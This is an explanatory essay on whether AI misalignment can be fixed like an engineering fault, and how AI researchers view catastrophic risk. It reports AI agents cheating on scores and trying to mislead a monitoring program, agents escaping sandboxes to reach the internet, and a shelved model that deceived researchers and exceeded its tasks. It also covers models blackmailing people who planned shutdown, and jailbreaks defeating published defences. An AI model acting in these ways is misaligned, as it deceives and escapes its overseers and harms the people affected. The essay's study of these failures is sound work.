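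Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. One of their examples is a tool that Epic, a medical-records company, sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers checked the tool, it missed two-thirds of cases. Such experiences make hospitals cautious, and Narayanan and Kapoor think no one will trust a system with important decisions until it has been reliable in less important ones. They therefore expect people to notice early if a system is badly misaligned.

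They do not expect one fix to solve everything. A model that writes a marketing email cannot detect whether the sender is a swindler, so they would put more of the defence in email filters and web browsers. For agents, they recommend established security methods such as monitoring and limited permissions.

This is plausible for hospitals and most other businesses, but AI companies adopt their own models almost immediately. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code was writing almost all the research code of the alignment researchers Leike leads there. At the start of 2025, people still wrote most of it by hand. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is OpenAI's first public model with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development. The agents that attacked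 Hugging Face were still in testing. Slow adoption gives customers time to adjust, but it offers little protection against harm inside the developer's laboratory.

### Weinberg's technological fix

The hope of solving social problems with inventions is much older than AI. In the 1960s Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American nuclear research centre, promoted it as the "technological fix". In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), he noted that a social remedy may require millions of people to change their behaviour, while an invention may require only a few decisions. He thought nuclear-powered desalination could relieve a water shortage without anyone using less water, and that the hydrogen bomb had made a major war less likely without making people more peaceful.

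Weinberg admitted that such fixes often leave the underlying problem unsolved and create new ones. He valued them mainly because they give people more time to work on the underlying problem. His critics took this concession more seriously than he did, because people who have a fix may stop working on the cause. In 1972 Weinberg called nuclear power a "Faustian bargain", because societies would get abundant energy but would have to guard the plants and waste for longer than most institutions last.

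*Three rules for technological fixes* (Sarewitz and Nelson, 2008) proposes three conditions for a fix to work. The technology should act directly on the cause of the problem, people should be able to agree on whether it has worked, and engineers should be improving a technique that already exists. A vaccine meets all three, but a new method of teaching children to read does not, because its results depend so much on the teacher, the school and the home.

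By these rules, some faults in AI are good candidates for a fix. If an agent deletes files outside its own folder, engineers can restrict its access and count how often the problem recurs. A superintelligence's possible pursuit of the wrong goal is a much weaker candidate, because researchers have no agreed way to tell whether a fix has worked.

### The four-year promise

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, announced a team to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one and have it do much of the remaining work.

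That December, the team published its best-known result, a promising start on one part of the problem. People may one day have to train models more capable than themselves, so the team tested whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one. It trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 then did about as well as GPT-3.5. That was much better than the weaker model, but worse than GPT-4 could do when trained on correct answers.

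Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team never received the promised 20%. Leike joined Anthropic and continued the same line of research there.

The deadline is July 2027, and the core problem remains unsolved. In September 2026, OpenAI published an essay that called for "extreme caution" and expressed concern that nobody is prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. The team's history shows that a forecast of a fix depends on whether a company will keep paying for the work when its products need the same resources. It does not show that four years was too short, because OpenAI never gave the team four years or the promised computers.

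### Ten years of patches against attackers

In 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy and colleagues, reported that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a network mislabel it. Researchers call such images adversarial examples, and they have been trying to fix this fault for more than a decade.

Many researchers proposed defences, and others soon broke them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven mainly made it harder to calculate which changes would fool the network, without removing the weakness. The three researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

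The most durable defence has been to train networks on adversarial examples. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained a network that correctly labelled about 94% of the unaltered pictures in a standard set of small images, and about 74% when an attacker could alter each picture within a standard limit. An undefended network scores close to zero under such attacks, so this is real progress, but protecting a network that labels small pictures is much simpler than protecting a chatbot that accepts any text.

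Chatbots are similarly vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attackers broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the inventors of most had reported near-zero attack success rates. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (November 2025), Gleave put the success rate of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, at 100% on frontier models within a week of testing.

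Patches make attacks harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The institute's testers needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first and more than seven hours for the second. OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, then used automated attackers to look for new ones. Seven hours of work will put off most casual users, but not a group willing to spend months planning an attack.

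LeCun could reply that jailbreaks exploit a design he would abandon. But his argument from aviation assumes that faults stay fixed once engineers repair them. That assumption mostly holds for metal fatigue, and much less so when an intelligent opponent is looking for the next weakness. If future AI systems try to hide their misbehaviour, their developers will face such an opponent even without a human attacker.

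### Letting AI do the repairs

The most ambitious hope is that AI will find the fixes. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Claude agents worked on the problem of a weak model supervising a stronger one. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that the agents outperformed human researchers. A larger study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested whether agents could mitigate ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks.

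For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method and wrote the code. If a monitoring program found no breach of the rules, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. The agents could see one another's results but not the test questions, and they could not train the small model to copy Claude.

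Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. If a model scores 40% before training and 70% afterwards, the method has closed half of the gap. Each fault had three to five tests, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the results, so the agents could not do well by mastering only some of the tests. For example, a method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gaps on three tests would score 43% (the cube root of their product), compared with an ordinary average of 63%. The agents also had to avoid clearly reducing the model's ability at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

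The agents improved the scores on all ten faults. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had not known about, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed as much as 96% of the gap and as little as 26%.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

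The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not see the results of their ideas and improve them. The agents' winning score was also the highest of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of about 3 points, the luckiest would appear about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

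A figure in Anthropic's summary makes the difference look larger than it was. It compares the average of the agents' winning methods from several runs, which closed 85% of the gap on deception, with the average of six people's proposals, which closed 20%. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that that proposal closed between 60% and 70% of the gap.

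Even so, the study is good evidence that AI can speed up some safety research. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding the computers it uses for training, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960. The researchers earned $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the gap using roughly 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8 reached 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. The two results are close, but Sonnet 5 had spent those 60 hours improving the early version's score on the same kind of automated audit that produced the 65%, whereas the main study had used that audit as a separate check.

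The agents need a test before they can improve anything, so they cannot fix a fault that nobody has noticed. A fault that appears once in a million tasks will rarely affect a test score. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures first among the ways this approach could go wrong. They also did not check whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title fairly describes the evidence by dropping "reliably" and limiting the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

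The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Usually they resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of the winning methods came from a cheating attempt. The monitor could catch the cheating because the agents tended to write down what they were doing, and Anthropic warns that future models may not.

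### Two pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI's decisions in the second half of 2026 show how fast a rich company can repair faults when it prioritises doing so. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused some of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. Some training had resumed by then, and OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

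During the pause, OpenAI improved its monitoring. According to Yicai's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), the new system should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of spotting suspicious activity, and it uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it watches. If it works as planned, this is a large improvement on July, when OpenAI took a week to trace the attack to its own agents, and it uses a manageable amount of computing power. Yicai quotes sceptics who point out that outsiders cannot check the improvements, and that a company could cite safety to explain a training run that had gone badly.

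Within a month, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error on 20 September to get limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* called it the second pause in three months. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and that they reached the live internet by using previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October without internet access.

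One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web's software relies on. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk. But they had not released a new version, so users remained exposed for months.

METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risks, announced on 22 October that they had found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

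The company had more trouble fixing the behaviour of a model. In early September OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. By the end of the month it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model had not met the company's safety standards.

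OpenAI explained that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done, as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI had reported progress on the same trait a few weeks before. The two statements are compatible, since the earlier report compared GPT-6 Astra with an older model, and OpenAI may have applied a stricter standard to GPT-6.1. But the improvement in one model did not guarantee good behaviour in the next.

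OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving its predecessor, GPT-6.1. InfoCity reports that the new model came with wider monitoring and stricter filters. Outsiders cannot tell from the release whether OpenAI corrected GPT-6.1's faults in those seven weeks or only removed their visible signs.

Employees expect the problem to get harder. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Staff said that their unreleased models were more capable than anything on the market but harder to control, and that some might never reach the public. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a limit on the most powerful systems until they can be reliably controlled.

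On 30 November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay, that smaller experiments continue, and that the company had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) adds that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable successors. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Dario Amodei still thinks AI can be built safely, and that he said the company would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

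So far these events fit the optimists' view fairly well. The harm was limited, engineers found causes, and repairs took days or weeks. But the companies did not always notice the faults promptly or tell others about them. KTVU reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and learned that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Engineers elsewhere could have checked their own tests months earlier if they had known.

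### Whether the worst failures will be visible

Two senior researchers at Anthropic have looked at much of the same evidence and reached different conclusions. In November 2025, Hubinger set out his worries in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Two months later, Leike published *Alignment is not solved*, with the more hopeful subtitle "But it increasingly looks solvable".

In early 2025, new models were deceiving testers and cheating on programming tasks, and many were willing to blackmail people who planned to shut them down. Leike feared that more reinforcement learning would make this worse. By the end of the year, however, automated audits found Anthropic's models much better aligned. After researchers added some training material about situations like the blackmail scenario, such behaviour fell to essentially zero and stayed there.

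He also considered whether the models had merely learned to recognise the audits. Anthropic removed training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested, and the final model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. This is decent evidence that the improvement was mostly real, at least for that model.

Evan Hubinger agrees that most current models are pretty well aligned. But he thinks developers have so far faced only the easy version of the problem, in which people can read what a model did and tell whether it was wrong. Misaligned models have mostly stated their bad intentions in their reasoning, where researchers could find them. He expects more capable models to hide their intentions better and to do work too complicated for people to check.

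Hubinger is most concerned about training models on long tasks such as running a business. A model that acquires money and influence will tend to do better at these tasks, so the training may reward a desire for power. A model with such a goal would have a reason to behave well until deployment so that nobody changed it. In early 2024 he put the chance of this becoming a catastrophic problem at 20–25%, and he thinks developers have barely begun the kind of training that would test it. He has become less worried that a model will become misaligned merely by learning to predict text, and has lowered his estimate of that risk from 5–10% to 1–5%.

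Leike and Hubinger both say that nobody knows how to align superintelligence, and both want AI to help find out. Leike argues that people only have to build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it. He says they could still follow its work because it would be in their own field. Hubinger calls this "a very good plan", but warns that people may have to solve some of the hard problems before they can trust such a system, and that a race between companies may leave too little time.

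One reader of Leike's essay objected that human scientists make different mistakes and correct one another, whereas a thousand copies of one model may share a blind spot. Reviewers, like the layers of a missile defence, make up for one another's mistakes only if they fail independently. Using models from different companies would help only if their training had not given them the same blind spot.

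Leike and Hubinger disagree mainly about whether failures will remain visible and correctable until the problem is solved. Leike expects a gradual transition in which researchers can improve their safeguards along with the models. Hubinger thinks developers' methods for finding faults may stop working before they have dealt with the worst ones, and that one of those could be irreversible.

The progress of the past two years does little to settle this, because it was likely under both views. Suppose someone undecided between them thinks such progress was 95% likely if Leike is right and 80% likely if Hubinger is right. Seeing it should raise her confidence in Leike's view only from 50% to 54%.

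According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. For example, if a new model goes wrong half as often as the last one, but each failure does ten times as much damage because people trust it with more, the expected damage is five times as high.

Companies and governments partly decide how much time researchers have. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He believes that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%, which would still be far above Stuart Russell's limit. His view also means that the technical fix depends on the kind of political agreement that Weinberg hoped inventions would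 make less necessary.

Hubinger proposes experiments that could better distinguish the two views. Researchers would train a model to have a hidden fault, then test whether their methods could detect and remove it. Repeated success on well-hidden faults would be much better evidence for Leike's view than further progress on obvious ones. Some doubt would remain, because a planted fault might not resemble one that arises by itself in a more capable model.

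## How many researchers hold each view

Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger work at the same company, and surveys give some idea of how many other researchers share their hopes and fears. In published surveys, pollsters don't seem to have asked researchers directly whether a developer should release a dangerous system, such as one with a known chance of killing people. They have asked whether AI does more good than harm, how fast it should advance, and how likely a catastrophe is. The answers don't show what researchers would do about a particular system.

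### Benefits against risks

The largest of the surveys comes from University College London. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses replies from 4,260 researchers who had recently published AI papers and were emailed in June and July 2024. Of these, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% said that the risks are greater.

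The 87% is weaker support for AI than it looks. It combines researchers who think AI's benefits clearly outweigh its risks with researchers who think the two are equal, and the second group has no strong reason to favour deployment. The question was also about AI in general, from spam filters and tumour scans to systems that could kill people. A researcher could think the benefits of AI as a whole outweigh its risks and still want to ban one kind, such as the fully autonomous agents that Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues oppose.

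Researchers' views of AI vary with its use. Those in the UCL survey wanted more government money for AI in healthcare and education, but were much less keen on military AI. In late 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers, who overwhelmingly opposed fellow researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons but objected less to other military work, especially logistics. The weapons question comes closer than the general questions to asking about a specific high-stakes autonomous system, but the answers don't show how much of the opposition is due to the risk of failure, because many people would object to a machine that decides whom to kill even if it never made a mistake.

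In 2025 Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard published a survey of 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them by their patterns of answers. According to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues, the largest group, 40.9%, was ambivalent, meaning its members saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 28.8% were "ambiguous", 20.6% were positive, 9.5% were sceptical and 0.2% were indifferent. The ambivalent group matters most here because people who see both high risks and high benefits can still disagree about whether to go ahead, and the survey does not show how they would divide.

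The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, polled 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. Of these, 67% worked in academia and 53% in North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Asked to choose, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), while 23% chose AGI.

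People who accept AI's risks also want an acceptable balance and think they have found one, so the 77% who favored that balance shouldn't be counted as opponents of risk. Also, 76% of the respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, which means many of them were choosing between useful work and a goal they considered out of reach. About 70% opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control the resulting systems. This is evidence against wide support for the strictest kind of refusal, though a person could support the research and still refuse to deploy what it produces.

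### How fast to go

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 authors from leading AI conferences and journals in October 2023. It asked them which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower speed, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one.

A poll of 103 researchers by the technology publication Cybernews, conducted between 1 and 9 October 2026, suggests more caution. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 39.2% wanted to slow the development of frontier systems and 15.7% wanted to pause it temporarily, a total of about 55%, while 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace.

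In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) says this suggests that unease is "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners". The 2023 figures suggest that unease already extended beyond campaigners. It is harder to say whether it has grown since, because the two polls asked different people different questions. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and nothing suggests that this sample was random.

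Some respondents may have been reacting to the news, since they answered shortly after OpenAI's second pause in training and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could wipe out humanity. But the attack on Hugging Face was real evidence, and the older surveys cannot show how researchers responded to it.

### The chance of a catastrophe

AI Impacts also asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer in 2023 was 5%, so at least half of the respondents gave that figure or a higher one. The 5% figure is the source of many headlines saying that AI researchers see a one-in-20 chance of extinction.

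In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland used the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, read one another's reasoning and then revise their ratings. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says that 272 experts from 37 countries took part over three rounds. They considered 24 categories of risk, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and the concentration of power. They judged that if current trends continue, 18 of the 24 are each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. With reasonable and affordable precautions, only five would remain above 10%, though all 24 would stay above 5%.

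In this study, a catastrophe means an event that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). An event could meet this definition without threatening civilisation, as Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005.

The experts' figures cannot be added up because the categories overlap. If each of the 18 risks had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% (1 − 0.9^18) if the risks were independent, but 10% if they all described the same event.

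Neil Thompson, who co-wrote the study, said that people would regard such risks as intolerable in aviation or nuclear power. Like Stuart Russell's argument, this combines an estimate, here supplied by the experts, with a judgement about what is tolerable. The experts were specialists in assessing AI risk, so their ratings do not show what most people who build AI systems think.

The UCL survey seems to show the opposite. Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer to "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

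### Why the results seem to conflict

A researcher's main worry doesn't show how likely she thinks other events are. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that AI eventually kills everyone, and is certain that criminals will use it for fraud next year. She may well name fraud as her main worry. If every researcher answered this way, AI Impacts would report a median of 5% and UCL would find nobody whose main worry was extinction.

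In the Cybernews poll, too, the same researchers can appear afraid of catastrophe, more worried about human misuse than misaligned systems, or optimistic, depending on which question is reported. When asked about the greatest danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose human misuse of AI, 28.2% chose effects on society such as the concentration of power, and 20.4% chose misaligned systems. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, yet nearly half expected AI's overall effect on humanity to be good.

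The difference between a worry and a probability only partly explains why so few researchers named extinction. A 5% chance of killing 8 billion people is 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from fraud or misinformation. Either most researchers do not rank dangers by expected deaths, or they do not take their own 5% figure very seriously.

UCL's sorting of the answers also lowers its figure somewhat. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam says that she and her colleagues coded the replies by hand after automatic sorting had worked badly, and that their own judgement shaped the categories. She writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. In the survey, 4.0% of answers fell under alignment and control, 2.0% under advanced AI, 1.6% under unspecified safety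 fears and 1.0% under human disempowerment. Adding these to the 3.4% gives 12.0% at most, since one answer could fall into several categories. That is slightly more than the share for malicious use, the largest single category.

But UCL also used several categories for misuse, and nearly 25% of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. So even if we count concerns about autonomous AI generously, about twice as many researchers worry mainly about what people will do with AI as about what AI might do by itself.

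### The dispute over the questions

AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many were written from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which many researchers doubt. He also thinks that few respondents analyze the risks carefully before giving a number.

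Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it. He objects that it asked about extinction without saying how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do. Other critics point out that AI Impacts has received money from effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity.

Katja Grace, who led the survey, answers that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. She also points out that she has written at length about the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. Her strongest evidence is in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which explains that the survey asked four different questions about outcomes like extinction, two to each respondent. The median answer was 5% for three of the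 questions and 10% for the other.

One of the four questions told respondents to assume that human-level machines will exist. That assumption does not explain the median of 5%, because AI Impacts got the same median from a question without it. This is a good answer to part of Dietterich's complaint.

The question with a median of 10% was about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, which is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. An event cannot be less likely than one of the ways it could happen, yet the median for this narrower question was twice the 5% median for the broader one, probably because the narrower question described a story that people could imagine. Different respondents answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. Still, if a few extra words can double the median, the 5% is a rough indication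 of concern, and nobody should use it in a calculation as if it were a failure rate.

O'Donovan and colleagues share Dietterich's view. They say that asking experts for probabilities hides their uncertainty and rules out other ways of describing the problem. Their own question is more open but still not neutral, because respondents have to pick one worry, which favours familiar and immediate harms over unlikely and enormous ones. The 3.4% therefore leaves out researchers who think extinction is the second most important danger.

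UCL's list of worries would be more useful to a university planning its ethics courses, and the AI Impacts question to a government deciding whether to fund work on extinction risk. Neither supports a general claim that researchers do or do not fear AI.

### Who answers

Most of the researchers whom these surveys contacted did not reply:

| Survey | Date | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
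| Zhang and colleagues | Late 2019 | 524 | 17% |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2,778 | About 14% |
| UCL | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | 7.6% |
| Bao and colleagues | Published 2025 | 2,352 | 8% |
| Field | Published 2025 | 111 | About 10% |

The UCL rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. The team invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 replies, or 4.3%.

A low response rate distorts the results only if the people who reply differ from those who don't, and nobody knows the direction of any distortion here. People who fear AI may be more eager to say so, but some of them may refuse to answer questions they consider badly framed. Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, ignored her survey invitation from AI Impacts because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers. She told Scientific American that busy senior people are probably less likely to reply. She also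 noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

Some survey results could hold despite fairly large response bias. In the UCL survey, 9% said that the risks outweigh the benefits. If people with that opinion were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 5%. If they were half as likely, it would be about 17%. They would have to be about ten times less likely to reply to make up half of all researchers, which is hard to believe. The finding that they are a minority is therefore fairly safe, at least for authors of AI papers in 2024.

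### Tools and agents

To explain why experts disagree, Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. He asked how strongly they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. People who thought that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Others expected advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls these two worldviews "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

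Overall, 35% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. The averages differed considerably by job:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
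| Researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups are very small. The averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh (1.29 is 9/7, for example) and those for industry are all multiples of one fourteenth, so the table probably describes seven safety researchers and 14 people from industry. Most of the safety researchers also came from the fellowship programme that funded Field's study, so they can hardly represent their profession.

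The two worldviews also overlap more than their names suggest. 43% of respondents agreed with the first worldview's statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed with the second's statement that researchers should be concerned about them. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. That is a reasonable position, because someone can think the public exaggerates a danger and still want the people who work with it to take it seriously.

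Field also asked when people should build AGI, offering the choices "never", "eventually, but not soon", "soon, but not as fast as possible" and "as fast as possible". Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". People in industry were more divided, and 36% of them, or about five people, preferred rapid development. Those who wanted AGI soon believed more strongly that an off switch would work, with an average agreement of 3.4, against 1.8 among those who would never build it. People may accept a risk more readily when they expect to be able to correct mistakes, or those who want AGI for other reasons may find it comforting to believe in an off switch.

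### What predicts a view

Field attributes the disagreement mainly to differences in familiarity with AI safety research. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people), 15% agreed that an AI can always be turned off, compared with 41% of the rest. He also asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things such as power and self-preservation. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those more familiar with it tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated.

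But this last correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. The direction of causation is also unclear. Reading about AI safety may make people worry, but worried people are also more likely to read about it, and the most worried may take jobs in the field.

Field's experiment gives a little evidence on whether sceptics simply have not met the arguments. Respondents read one of four short texts, including a warning by Stuart Russell and, for comparison, a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Their opinions barely changed, and the effect did not depend clearly on which text they read. If unfamiliarity explained their scepticism, one might expect a good summary to move some of them, but years of study might still change opinions that a few minutes of reading did not.

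Each side also accuses the other of ignorance. In an earlier AI Impacts survey, most of the 118 researchers who answered a question on the subject thought that misunderstandings of AI research played a large part in concerns about AI risk. Grace (2017) read their explanations and concluded that many were making the same point: AI could do impressive things only on narrow, carefully specified problems, so human-level AI was extremely far away. The models of 2026 can do impressive things on much broader problems, so one of the main reasons for scepticism in that survey has become much weaker.

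Grace suspected that researchers also disagreed about how early to prepare for a danger. Many AI researchers took for granted that nobody should worry decades in advance, so they assumed that anyone who was worried expected dangerous AI soon. The two sides might have agreed on the date and differed only on when to start preparing.

Expectations about AGI also predict opinions in the UCL survey. About half of the respondents (51%) thought that AGI is inevitable, and 24% did not. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). But they were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Knowing that a researcher expects AGI is therefore not enough to tell whether she would deploy it.

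Employer and gender seem to matter less to researchers' views on catastrophe. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI, but similar proportions of company and university researchers named existential risk as their main worry. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8% versus 4%) and more likely to insist that regulators consider how AI affects different groups. These differences are mainly about which harms deserve attention, so we can infer little from them about how much risk a person would accept.

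None of these correlations shows who is right. People who know the vocabulary of astrology are more likely to believe in it, just as people who know the most about vaccines are more likely to trust them, but only the second belief is true. People paid by AI companies have a reason to play down the risks, and people paid by safety organisations have a reason to stress them, but either group may have good arguments. The same was true in 1985, when David Parnas and his opponents questioned one another's motives.

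### Forecasters who argued for eight weeks

Checking people's predictions against what happens is a better way to find out who is right. The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public for measurable predictions about AI and tracks their accuracy, according to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time for it to be useful, but a good record on nearer-term questions might show whose judgement to trust.

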